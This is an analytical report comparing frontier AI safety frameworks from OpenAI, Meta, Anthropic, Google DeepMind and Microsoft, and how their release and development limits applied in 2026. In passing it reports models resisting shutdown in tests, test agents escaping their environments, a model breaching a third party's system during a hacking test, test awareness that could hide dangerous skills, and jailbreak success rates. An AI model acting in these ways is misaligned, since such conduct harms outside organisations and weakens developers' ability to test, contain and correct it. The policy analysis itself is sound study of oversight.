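Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI's obligations would have depended on which half of the older critical definition Astra met. Astra did not meet the first half, which required working exploits in all software, since it failed on 12 of the 22 targets in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. The second half concerned new attacks from a general goal. The expert assessments come close to this, because Astra received a goal and found its own way to attack hardened software, but they did not involve attacking a real organisation from start to finish.

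If Astra met neither half, its score before safeguards would have been high. OpenAI could then have continued training it without any pause.

If Astra met the second half, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that brought the score down to High, and reliable evidence that Astra would not start Critical-level tasks unless told to. The honeypot test is the right kind of evidence for this, but it is limited because it used only two planted targets. A forecast could also have stopped training earlier, as in the 2023 text's six-month example, but before the August tests OpenAI had not publicly forecast that Astra would reach Critical.

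OpenAI's partial pause fits the 2023 rule better than the rule in force at the time. In August 2026, OpenAI resumed tasks one by one under stricter controls, starting with safety research, which is roughly what the exceptions in the 2023 rule allowed.

The old deployment limit, a score of medium after safeguards, would have been harder to meet. The ordinary version might have passed, since it rarely completed requests for exploits, although successful jailbreaks would have counted against it. The version for Daybreak Blue users completed most such requests and would probably have scored high in a retest. To give those users access, OpenAI would have had to argue that its vetting alone reduced the remaining risk to medium.

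### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI presented its response as evidence that the framework had worked. It compared Astra's case to 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and it also strengthened safeguards before a rating. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud that "we are erring on the side of caution", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

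OpenAI also cited the two-week pause as proof that it was "pacing model development". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That claim is hard to reconcile with its later statement that it paused training after the breach to harden its systems. OpenAI deserves credit for accepting a costly delay, but the evidence that the Critical threshold caused the pause is weak.

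The Next Web judged that the steps announced on 7 August followed the framework's rules for such a capable model. That is a fair description of the isolation, access restrictions and monitoring, but the outlet overlooked the instruction to halt. It also asked whether OpenAI had acted in time, because the company's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks.

Several experts argued in July that the models behind the Hugging Face breach had already reached Critical. If they were right, the obligation to halt began before OpenAI had its results for Astra. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, which suggests that the danger was greater inside the company than outside it.

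Mowshowitz's warning that a pause must come before a model reaches Critical also applies to Astra. OpenAI discovered what Astra could do by testing a model that already existed, and then had to stop internal work with it that didn't meet the new controls, so at least part of the risk came before the controls. OpenAI could answer that nobody can measure a capability before a model has it, but that is why its framework also covers models forecast to reach Critical.

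Other observers doubted that OpenAI was stopping at all. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, and reported that OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually. Planning to release a model once its safeguards are ready is consistent with the framework. But OpenAI stated its intention three weeks before it announced that the safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders had reason to ask whether it would have accepted a finding that they were not.

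Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. It added that both companies were taking precautions but "neither is stopping". Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in how their safeguards compare, and its claim does not settle whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

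### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and to involve outside organisations. It wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to take more account of the environments models work in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical threshold.

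OpenAI changed its practice without waiting for the new text. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI calls the evaluation "blocking", meaning that a model that fails cannot go into use. This adds a check between training and internal use, a stage that neither original limit clearly covered.

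OpenAI also returned to the question behind its February dispute with the Midas Project. It wrote in the system card that the framework required safeguards for internal use "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This wording is consistent with OpenAI's argument that the requirement depends on both abilities. Because Astra has both, the case did not test whether hacking ability alone is enough to trigger it.

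OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had already announced by name, over safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In November 2026, OpenAI described frontier risk in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. These stages fit the events of the summer better than a division into development and deployment. The Hugging Face breach happened during research, the new alignment evaluation controls internal deployment, and the Daybreak restrictions apply to external deployment. But the instruction to halt at Critical remained in force.

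There is also a dispute about who now does this work. OpenAI denies the report, described by Constantin, that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. Disbanding the team would not by itself breach the 2025 framework, which gives the team no duties by name and makes the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the safety organisation responsible for overseeing the framework. The public dispute about the team's existence does not show whether the people who test models still have enough staff, computing power and independence, which a reviewer would need to know.

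## Meta's framework and its limits for release and development

Meta set limits much like OpenAI's 2023 pair but worded them more bluntly. In its Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) defined three levels of risk, each with an instruction: "Release", "Do not release" and "Stop development". At the time, Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so it could not have undone a mistaken release. In April 2026, Meta replaced both prohibitions with rules that let work continue under safeguards.

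The table shows the 2025 rule. "Uplift" means the extra help a model provides compared with existing tools, and a threat scenario describes how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe.

| Level and instruction | When a model is at this level | Security | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: "Release" | It "would not provide significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" | Depends on the release strategy | Chooses safeguards according to test results and the release strategy |
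| High: "Do not release" | It provides significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario | "Access is limited to a core research team", with protections against hacking and theft | "Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels" |
| Critical: "Stop development" | It "would uniquely enable the execution of at least one of the threat scenarios", and the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context" | "Access is strictly limited to a small number of experts", with protections "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Pauses development to investigate; if nothing else prevents the catastrophe, does "not further develop the model" until it has identified adequate safeguards |

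Meta's limits on release and development were both conditional. Meta could release a High model once safeguards reduced its risk to moderate, and OpenAI's 2023 rule allowed release after a similar reduction. Meta could resume developing a Critical model once it had "adequate" safeguards, but it did not define "adequate", whereas OpenAI had specified the level that safeguards must reach.

Meta's framework covered internal use more clearly than OpenAI's by allowing only a core research team to use a High model. Meta's promise to prevent theft was weaker for Critical models than for High ones, because only the Critical promise was limited to what is "commercially practicable".

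### How Meta assigned a level

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do. Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backwards:

1. It listed catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons.
2. It wrote one or more threat scenarios for each outcome, consulting outside experts where it thought this necessary.
3. It identified "enabling capabilities", the skills a model would need for each scenario.
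4. It planned to test an early version of each new model for those skills, and to continue training if the model was not good enough at them.
5. If the model was good enough, Meta would test whether someone could carry out the scenario with it. These tests might include uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools.

An outcome also had to meet four criteria, including that the danger was new. OpenAI drew on these criteria when it revised its own framework two months later.

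Meta argued that the outcomes it wants to prevent change less than AI capabilities do, so thresholds based on outcomes should last longer. It also wanted to avoid rating a model as dangerous because of one capability, since that capability can have good and bad uses. Outcome-based thresholds could prevent some needless restrictions, but they make ratings harder to check. A tester applying OpenAI's cybersecurity definitions has to find out whether a model can build certain exploits. Meta's testers also had to estimate what attackers could achieve without the model.

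That estimate matters most at Critical. According to Meta, a model reaches this level if a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, a model that made a catastrophic attack ten times as likely would not be Critical if a skilled group could still carry out the attack without it. It would also not be Critical if a rival's model could help attackers in the same way, because they would not need Meta's model in particular. A rival's release could therefore have loosened Meta's development limit without any announcement, whereas OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its safeguards for that reason.

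The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, criticised the word "uniquely" in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* as unclear and for narrowing the thresholds. Meta said it wanted to avoid "unduly hindering innovation" in models that pose no catastrophic risk. That aim supports asking whether a model makes a real difference to an attacker, but not requiring that the attack be impossible without it.

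The definitions in Meta's table also do not cover a model that enables a scenario, but not uniquely. Critical requires that the model uniquely enable a scenario, and High excludes models that enable any scenario. Meta presumably meant to treat such a model as High.

### One attack scenario at each level

In Meta's first cybersecurity scenario, an attacker automates an entire attack on a company with fully patched software and state-of-the-art defences. The attacker might demand a ransom or steal the company's most valuable secrets, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge on the black market. As an example of a capability that would enable this, Meta gives reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level.

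Suppose Meta tests three versions of an imaginary model:

- **Moderate.** The first version fails most professional challenges and gives attackers little help. Meta can release it, including its weights.
- **High.** The second version greatly speeds up breaking into a network and gaining wider access, but a person still has to plan the attack and connect the steps. Only the core research team can use it until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.
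- **Critical.** The third version completes the attack alone. No other tool can do this, and Meta has no safeguard that would work for the release it plans. Meta pauses development.

During the pause, Meta reduces the risk as far as it can, then looks for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a new threat scenario to the framework and rates the model again, which may lower the rating to High. If it finds none, development stays on hold until adequate safeguards are in place.

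Meta's reason for this procedure is that a scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. This makes sense in biology, where a small group in one scenario gains enough scientific skill for complex work with dangerous agents but might still lack materials. In the cybersecurity example, the scenario is almost identical to the outcome, so it is hard to see what barrier could remain. The procedure also lets Meta change what counts as Critical after a model has met the definition.

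Stein-Perlman thought that Meta's threshold for cyber outcomes "seems very high", and a model that could attack thousands of poorly defended companies would indeed not meet it. In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, he also called the commitment "very high-level", like OpenAI's, and found the safeguards Meta described unpromising. The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta considered only misuse by people. A model that caused harm on its own initiative would therefore have fallen outside both limits.

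### What "release" means for downloadable models

Meta defined release to include "closed deployment" inside the company or in Meta's products, limited release to trusted partners, and full release of a trained model for outside research and development. Read literally, "Do not release" barred Meta from using a High model in its own apps as well as from offering it for download. Elsewhere in the document, Meta promised only not to release such a model "externally". The stricter reading fits the table better, because the table limited access to a core research team, and a model in an app would reach people outside that team.

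Meta's examples of safeguards included further training, filters against misuse, blocks on certain countries and staged release. Most of these stop working once people have the weights, so if a model were High before safeguards, Meta would find it very hard to reduce the risk of a downloadable version to moderate.

The development limit also depended on how Meta planned to release the model, because a model was Critical only if Meta could not control the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The same model might be Critical if Meta intended to publish its weights but below Critical if it would stay on Meta's own servers. Meta could therefore end a halt in development just by changing its release plan. That is reasonable if the only danger is misuse by the public, but it does not address theft or a model that escapes during training.

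Meta intended to keep publishing its models' weights. It argued that outside experts could then examine the models and help improve the tests. "Open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential," it wrote in its announcement, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*.

### What changed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced the document with a much longer second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

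| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for High | The model provides significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deploying the model "could substantially contribute to" a threat scenario |
| Consequence of High | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate; only a core research team has access | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower; tighter controls on access to the weights |
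| Test for Critical | The model uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Consequence of Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations", if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

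The condition for releasing a High model hardly changed, because both versions of Meta's framework require safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. The new heading describes this condition more accurately than "Do not release" did. The more important change is that the second version drops the restriction of access to a core research team. It counts internal use as deployment, but adds that some requirements do not apply to every kind of deployment. In biology, for example, it requires strong evidence that a High model's safeguards work only before external deployment, so it is unclear whether staff can use the model widely before the safeguards are ready.

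Meta made its Critical threshold, which limits development, easier to reach. A model need only be a "material factor" in an outcome to "substantially contribute" to it. Critical now also covers dangers that arise during development, such as theft of the weights or a model acting autonomously in training. However, reaching Critical no longer triggers an automatic pause.

The table and the text below it set different conditions for continuing to develop a Critical model. The table allows it if catastrophic risks are at levels Meta considers acceptable. In the text, Meta promises to stop until it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta adds that the security a Critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", since developers need broad access to the model.

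Meta's new version also answers several criticisms of the old one:

- It adds loss of control as a third area, covering models that people can no longer reliably test or monitor.
- The first cybersecurity scenario no longer requires a target with the best available defences. Typical security for that kind of target is enough, but the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
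- When Meta asks whether a danger is new, it now compares the model with a world without general-purpose AI. Under the 2025 wording, each generation of models could have become part of the baseline for the next.

Meta could still release models openly. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it wrote that the new standards apply to its frontier models "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models". Before publishing weights, Meta has to consider attackers who retrain the model. It also promises to estimate the worst case by training the model in dangerous fields itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If Meta later opens a model it first released as closed, it will update its published risk assessment.

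### How much Meta leaves to judgement

In 2025 Meta set no numerical thresholds. It argued that the science of testing was not robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so experts would weigh the evidence and senior managers would approve the final assessment. The second version of the framework gives some figures.

In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives a model ten attempts at each. If the model solves less than 75% of the challenges in every category, it is rated Moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated High, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. Meta would confirm the High rating if the model carried out one complete attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off any standard alarm, or produced a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. Meta sets no comparable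 test for a Critical rating.

Meta also gives an example of how well safeguards should work in biology. On BioTIER, a set of requests related to biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use jailbreaks. Outsiders can check these figures, which is an advantage over OpenAI's undefined "sufficiently minimize". But a safeguard that fails in up to 60% of attacks offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. Meta says it may raise the requirement for more dangerous models, and it monitors safeguards after release.

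Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level before safeguards are taken into account. The Chief AI Officer, who supervises the director, must also approve deployment. Meta involves other reviewers "as needed", and its board oversees compliance, but the framework does not require an outside body to agree to these decisions.

### The framework applied to Muse Spark

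Meta first used the new framework for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta rated the model as likely High in chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta then added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and longer-term monitoring of users. It judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower and released the model.

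The deployed system scored 98% on BioTIER, far above Meta's 80% requirement. In a broader test of disallowed content, attackers who adapted their requests over several turns succeeded against the model 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This test did not focus on biology, so it does not contradict the rating.

Meta placed Muse Spark below High in cybersecurity. The model solved 65% of a standard set of hacking challenges on its first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of nearly the same set. Irregular, which also tested Astra, similarly found in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model could carry out individual attack techniques but not complete a full attack.

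The safety organisation Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta begins by testing whether a model lacks dangerous skills, so a model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly could pass. Meta found evidence that test awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model.

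Muse Spark came close to a limit in Meta's own framework on a test for behaviour such as resisting shutdown. It showed such behaviour 47.7% of the time, and the framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum for models with certain advanced skills. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the test. Meta published the maximum and the result in the same month, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the maximum before it knew the score.

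Meta gave a similar rating to Muse Spark Contemplating, a related version of the model. According to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta could not rule out a High rating in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and it relied on the same safeguards to reduce the risk.

Cybersecurity became a concern with Muse Spark 1.1, which solved 93% of the hacking challenges, though it completed only 0.5% of attempts at long, multi-step attacks. In the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), Meta kept the High rating in chemistry and biology and wrote that it could not rule out High in cybersecurity. Meta concluded that additional safeguards reduced the risk in both areas to moderate or lower. It released the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. On the test for misbehaviour such as resisting shutdown, the score fell to 1.1%.

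These releases tested Meta's deployment limit but not its development limit, because Meta rated none of the models Critical. The models were also closed, and DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as a move away from Meta's open-weight strategy. The framework would have made an open release difficult, because Meta relied partly on monitoring users to reduce the risk. However, Meta may have made the change for commercial reasons rather than because of the framework.

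### The breach that Meta disclosed in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's system during a hacking test. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called it the third such case in recent weeks. Irregular, which was running the test for Meta, had accidentally left the model with internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (2026).

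In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. She treated the breach as an example of the risks of using models internally before release, but asked Meta for a timeline. Meta did not say in its statement when the test took place, so it is unclear whether the breach happened during development or after Meta released the model in July.

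The breach is weak evidence that the model had reached Critical. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said the model "didn't need to be clever" to get in, and a single break-in is far from the large-scale casualties or significant financial loss in Meta's scenarios. But a model can harm an outsider during a test without being Critical. Meta includes testing in its definition of development, yet its measures for a High model mainly concern deployment and theft of the weights. It lists the loss of "ability to contain AI" only as an emerging risk that needs further research, and sets no threshold or required safeguards for it.

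The framework is clearer about what should follow, with Meta promising to update its published risk assessment promptly if circumstances change in a way that materially alters it. Meta gives a "major incident" involving the model as an example but does not define "major". Blunt Rochester requested answers by 7 September on who could approve tests with fewer refusals, whether staff had watched the test in real time, and what Meta had changed since. By 2 September, Meta had released another model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Meta had also promised a "full retrospective" on the breach, but it is not known to have published one.

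## Which other developers adopted separate limits

Meta's 2025 framework is the closest match to OpenAI's 2023 rule, because both stop a model's release at one level of danger and its development at a higher one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also limited both release and development, but each applied both limits at the same level of danger. Amazon and xAI limited only release.

### How common the limits are

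METR, which says it introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, has since compared the frameworks that companies published. In December 2025 it found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42 (a technology company in the United Arab Emirates), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

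The counts depend on how METR classified some vague clauses. It credits NVIDIA with a limit on development for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but NVIDIA does not say when a pause would be necessary. It does not credit Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, with a limit on deployment, although Magic requires safeguards before it makes a dangerous model widely available. A clause can also be clearly present but weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%.

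The table compares the limits. Anthropic's original wording is as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and its newer wording is from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The clauses for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 are those METR quoted in December 2025, and later versions may differ.

| Developer and date | Limit on release | Limit on development | Is the development limit higher? | Does it forbid, or only require safeguards? |
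|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Medium or below after safeguards | High or below after safeguards | Yes | Forbids each step until safeguards lower the score |
| Meta, February 2025 | "Do not release" at High | "Stop development" at Critical | Yes | Forbids each step until safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No release until safeguards are adequate | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind | No | Forbids both until safeguards catch up |
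| Anthropic, July 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations that depend on competitors | The same | No | Requires delay only in those situations; otherwise Anthropic states its plans |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Risk must be acceptable "for further development or deployment" | The same | No | Requires safeguards; implies a halt without spelling one out |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Risk "remains at medium once mitigations have been applied" | "pause development and deployment" if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough | No | Requires safeguards, then forbids both if they are not enough |
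| Amazon, as of December 2025 | "will not deploy" above its thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place" | None | No second limit | Forbids release until safeguards are adequate |
| xAI, as of December 2025 | Model answers "less than 1 out of 20" restricted biology and chemistry questions | None | No second limit | Requires safeguards that meet the figure |
| G42, as of December 2025 | "deployment must be restricted" if protection against misuse falls short | Development "must be paused" if security falls short | No | Forbids each step until the matching safeguards are in place |
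| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Controlled release above a yellow line; possible halt above a red line | Possible halt above the red line | Partly | Requires safeguards at the yellow line; calls for a halt at the red line |

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. In October 2024, Anthropic redefined the levels as sets of safeguards so that it could match them to particular dangerous abilities instead of whole models. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate measures.

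Each level paired a deployment standard, which covered misuse of the model by people with access to it, with a security standard, which covered theft of its weights. For example, both standards at the third level, ASL-3, applied to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons.

If Anthropic could not meet a standard at once, version 2.2 set out what would follow, in clauses quoted by METR:

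1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. These might include blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network.
2. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw a released model that failed the deployment standard and replace it with a less capable one. If the failure concerned security, Anthropic would delete the weights.
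3. Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater capability until it met the security standard. It would compare each new model with the old one during pretraining, and pause if the new one caught up.

Anthropic's limits on deployment and development therefore began at the same threshold, but it needed different safeguards to lift each one. If it had good security, it could keep training even when a model's refusals were too weak for release. If its security was weak, it had to stop training comparable models and might have to destroy the one it had, even if that model's refusals were good. This was stricter than OpenAI's 2023 rule, which required OpenAI to harden its security for a high-risk model but let it keep training in the meantime.

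This division suits the danger of theft, because outsiders can steal a model that is still in training but cannot yet misuse it through a product. It works less well for a model that might act against its developer. When Anthropic revised the security standard in May 2025, it wrote that its concern about models able to automate AI research was mostly internal sabotage by the model, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights. For models that reached this threshold, it also required a written case explaining how it had dealt with misalignment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said the possibility was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway.

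Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy well before 2026. In 2023 Stein-Perlman had cited the policy's safety buffer as an example for OpenAI to follow. Anthropic dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it did not think anyone could yet predict how much margin a test should leave. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The May 2025 revision no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that a jailbreak was a more likely route to large-scale misuse. The change still made it easier to meet the standard on which continued training depended.

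### What Anthropic did to its commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that every developer of a dangerous model make a strong argument for the model's safety, but says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

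Anthropic's reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to study the most capable models. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. In it, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

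- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

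In a third situation, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

The term "highly capable" applies only if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic measures this doubling by results, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but could not automate research would not trigger either delay. For that model, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about hacking, the field in which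 OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

The two commitments also do not cover a close race with a careless competitor, which is Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite. In that situation Anthropic may continue, but it must explain its decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If its case depends heavily on what other developers are doing, it must compare its models with theirs, set out the benefits of going ahead and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must both approve the report. These requirements are more demanding than OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards after a rival's release, which does not require board approval. But Anthropic's duty is to explain its decision, whereas OpenAI's clause at least requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the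 rival.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that Anthropic itself found reasonable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is true, but under those versions Anthropic would have had to revise the policy publicly before continuing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can often continue without a revision because the commitment does not apply.

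Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause at any time. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the decision followed growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once been Anthropic's closest allies. Earlier that month, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That report does not show that either commitment to delay applied.

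Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that opposes a general halt to AI development. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes safe development is possible. But he wants the industry to slow down, and he proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic had already announced in October that it would write a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A speed limit would differ from OpenAI's rule because a developer could keep improving a model of any capability as long as it did not go too fast.

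### Google DeepMind's separate safeguards

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024. It had separate sets of measures for security and deployment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Both sets applied at Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

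Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind would accept the risk of a model that has reached one of these levels for misuse if deployment measures have reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level and protection of the weights has reached a recommended standard. The safeguards are separate, but Google DeepMind makes a single decision on whether the risk is acceptable "for further development or deployment". Read literally, this means a model still in training might need safeguards against public misuse. G42's framework is clearer because it calls for a pause in development when security is poor and a restriction on deployment when protection against misuse is poor.

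Google DeepMind also leaves itself several ways to satisfy the test. It presents the conditions as examples, not a complete list. It can consider its security adequate if other models with similar capabilities have the same level of security, so careless competitors could lower the standard without Google DeepMind announcing a change. It can also release a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. METR counts the passage as a condition for halting both deployment and development, but Google DeepMind describes only when risk is acceptable and doesn't state what it would do with a model that failed the test.

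Google DeepMind has a firmer procedure for release. It prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough, and an internal governance body must approve it before the company releases the model externally. Large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research needs the same approval. OpenAI also introduced a rule for large-scale internal use in 2025, but applied it to models that are good at hacking. A model that is dangerous in only one of these ways could therefore face a check on internal use at one company but not the other.

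Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of its normal development. This partly answers Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI that a developer has to act before the dangerous model exists. But the statement only describes a practice and does not set a lower limit at which work must stop.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaced this text on 17 April 2026. It added thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical ones in some fields, raised one of the security standards, and merged the sections on misalignment and AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, considers the new levels and stronger security an improvement but finds the new section on governance thin. Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

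### Microsoft's four levels

In February 2025, Microsoft introduced a scale that rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four labels OpenAI used in 2023. Microsoft's definitions for weapons also resemble OpenAI's. The scale appears in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a title OpenAI gave to its own document the following year.

| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, as quoted by METR |
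|---|---|---|
| Medium | Helps people who are already experts | Gives some help to an expert with a doctorate in creating a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat | Meaningfully helps an expert create a new threat, or someone with a science or engineering education create a known one |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the work itself using connected equipment | Meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to create a known one |

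OpenAI and Microsoft use the same steps, except that Microsoft left out the third way a model can reach OpenAI's critical level, which is by doing the work by itself.

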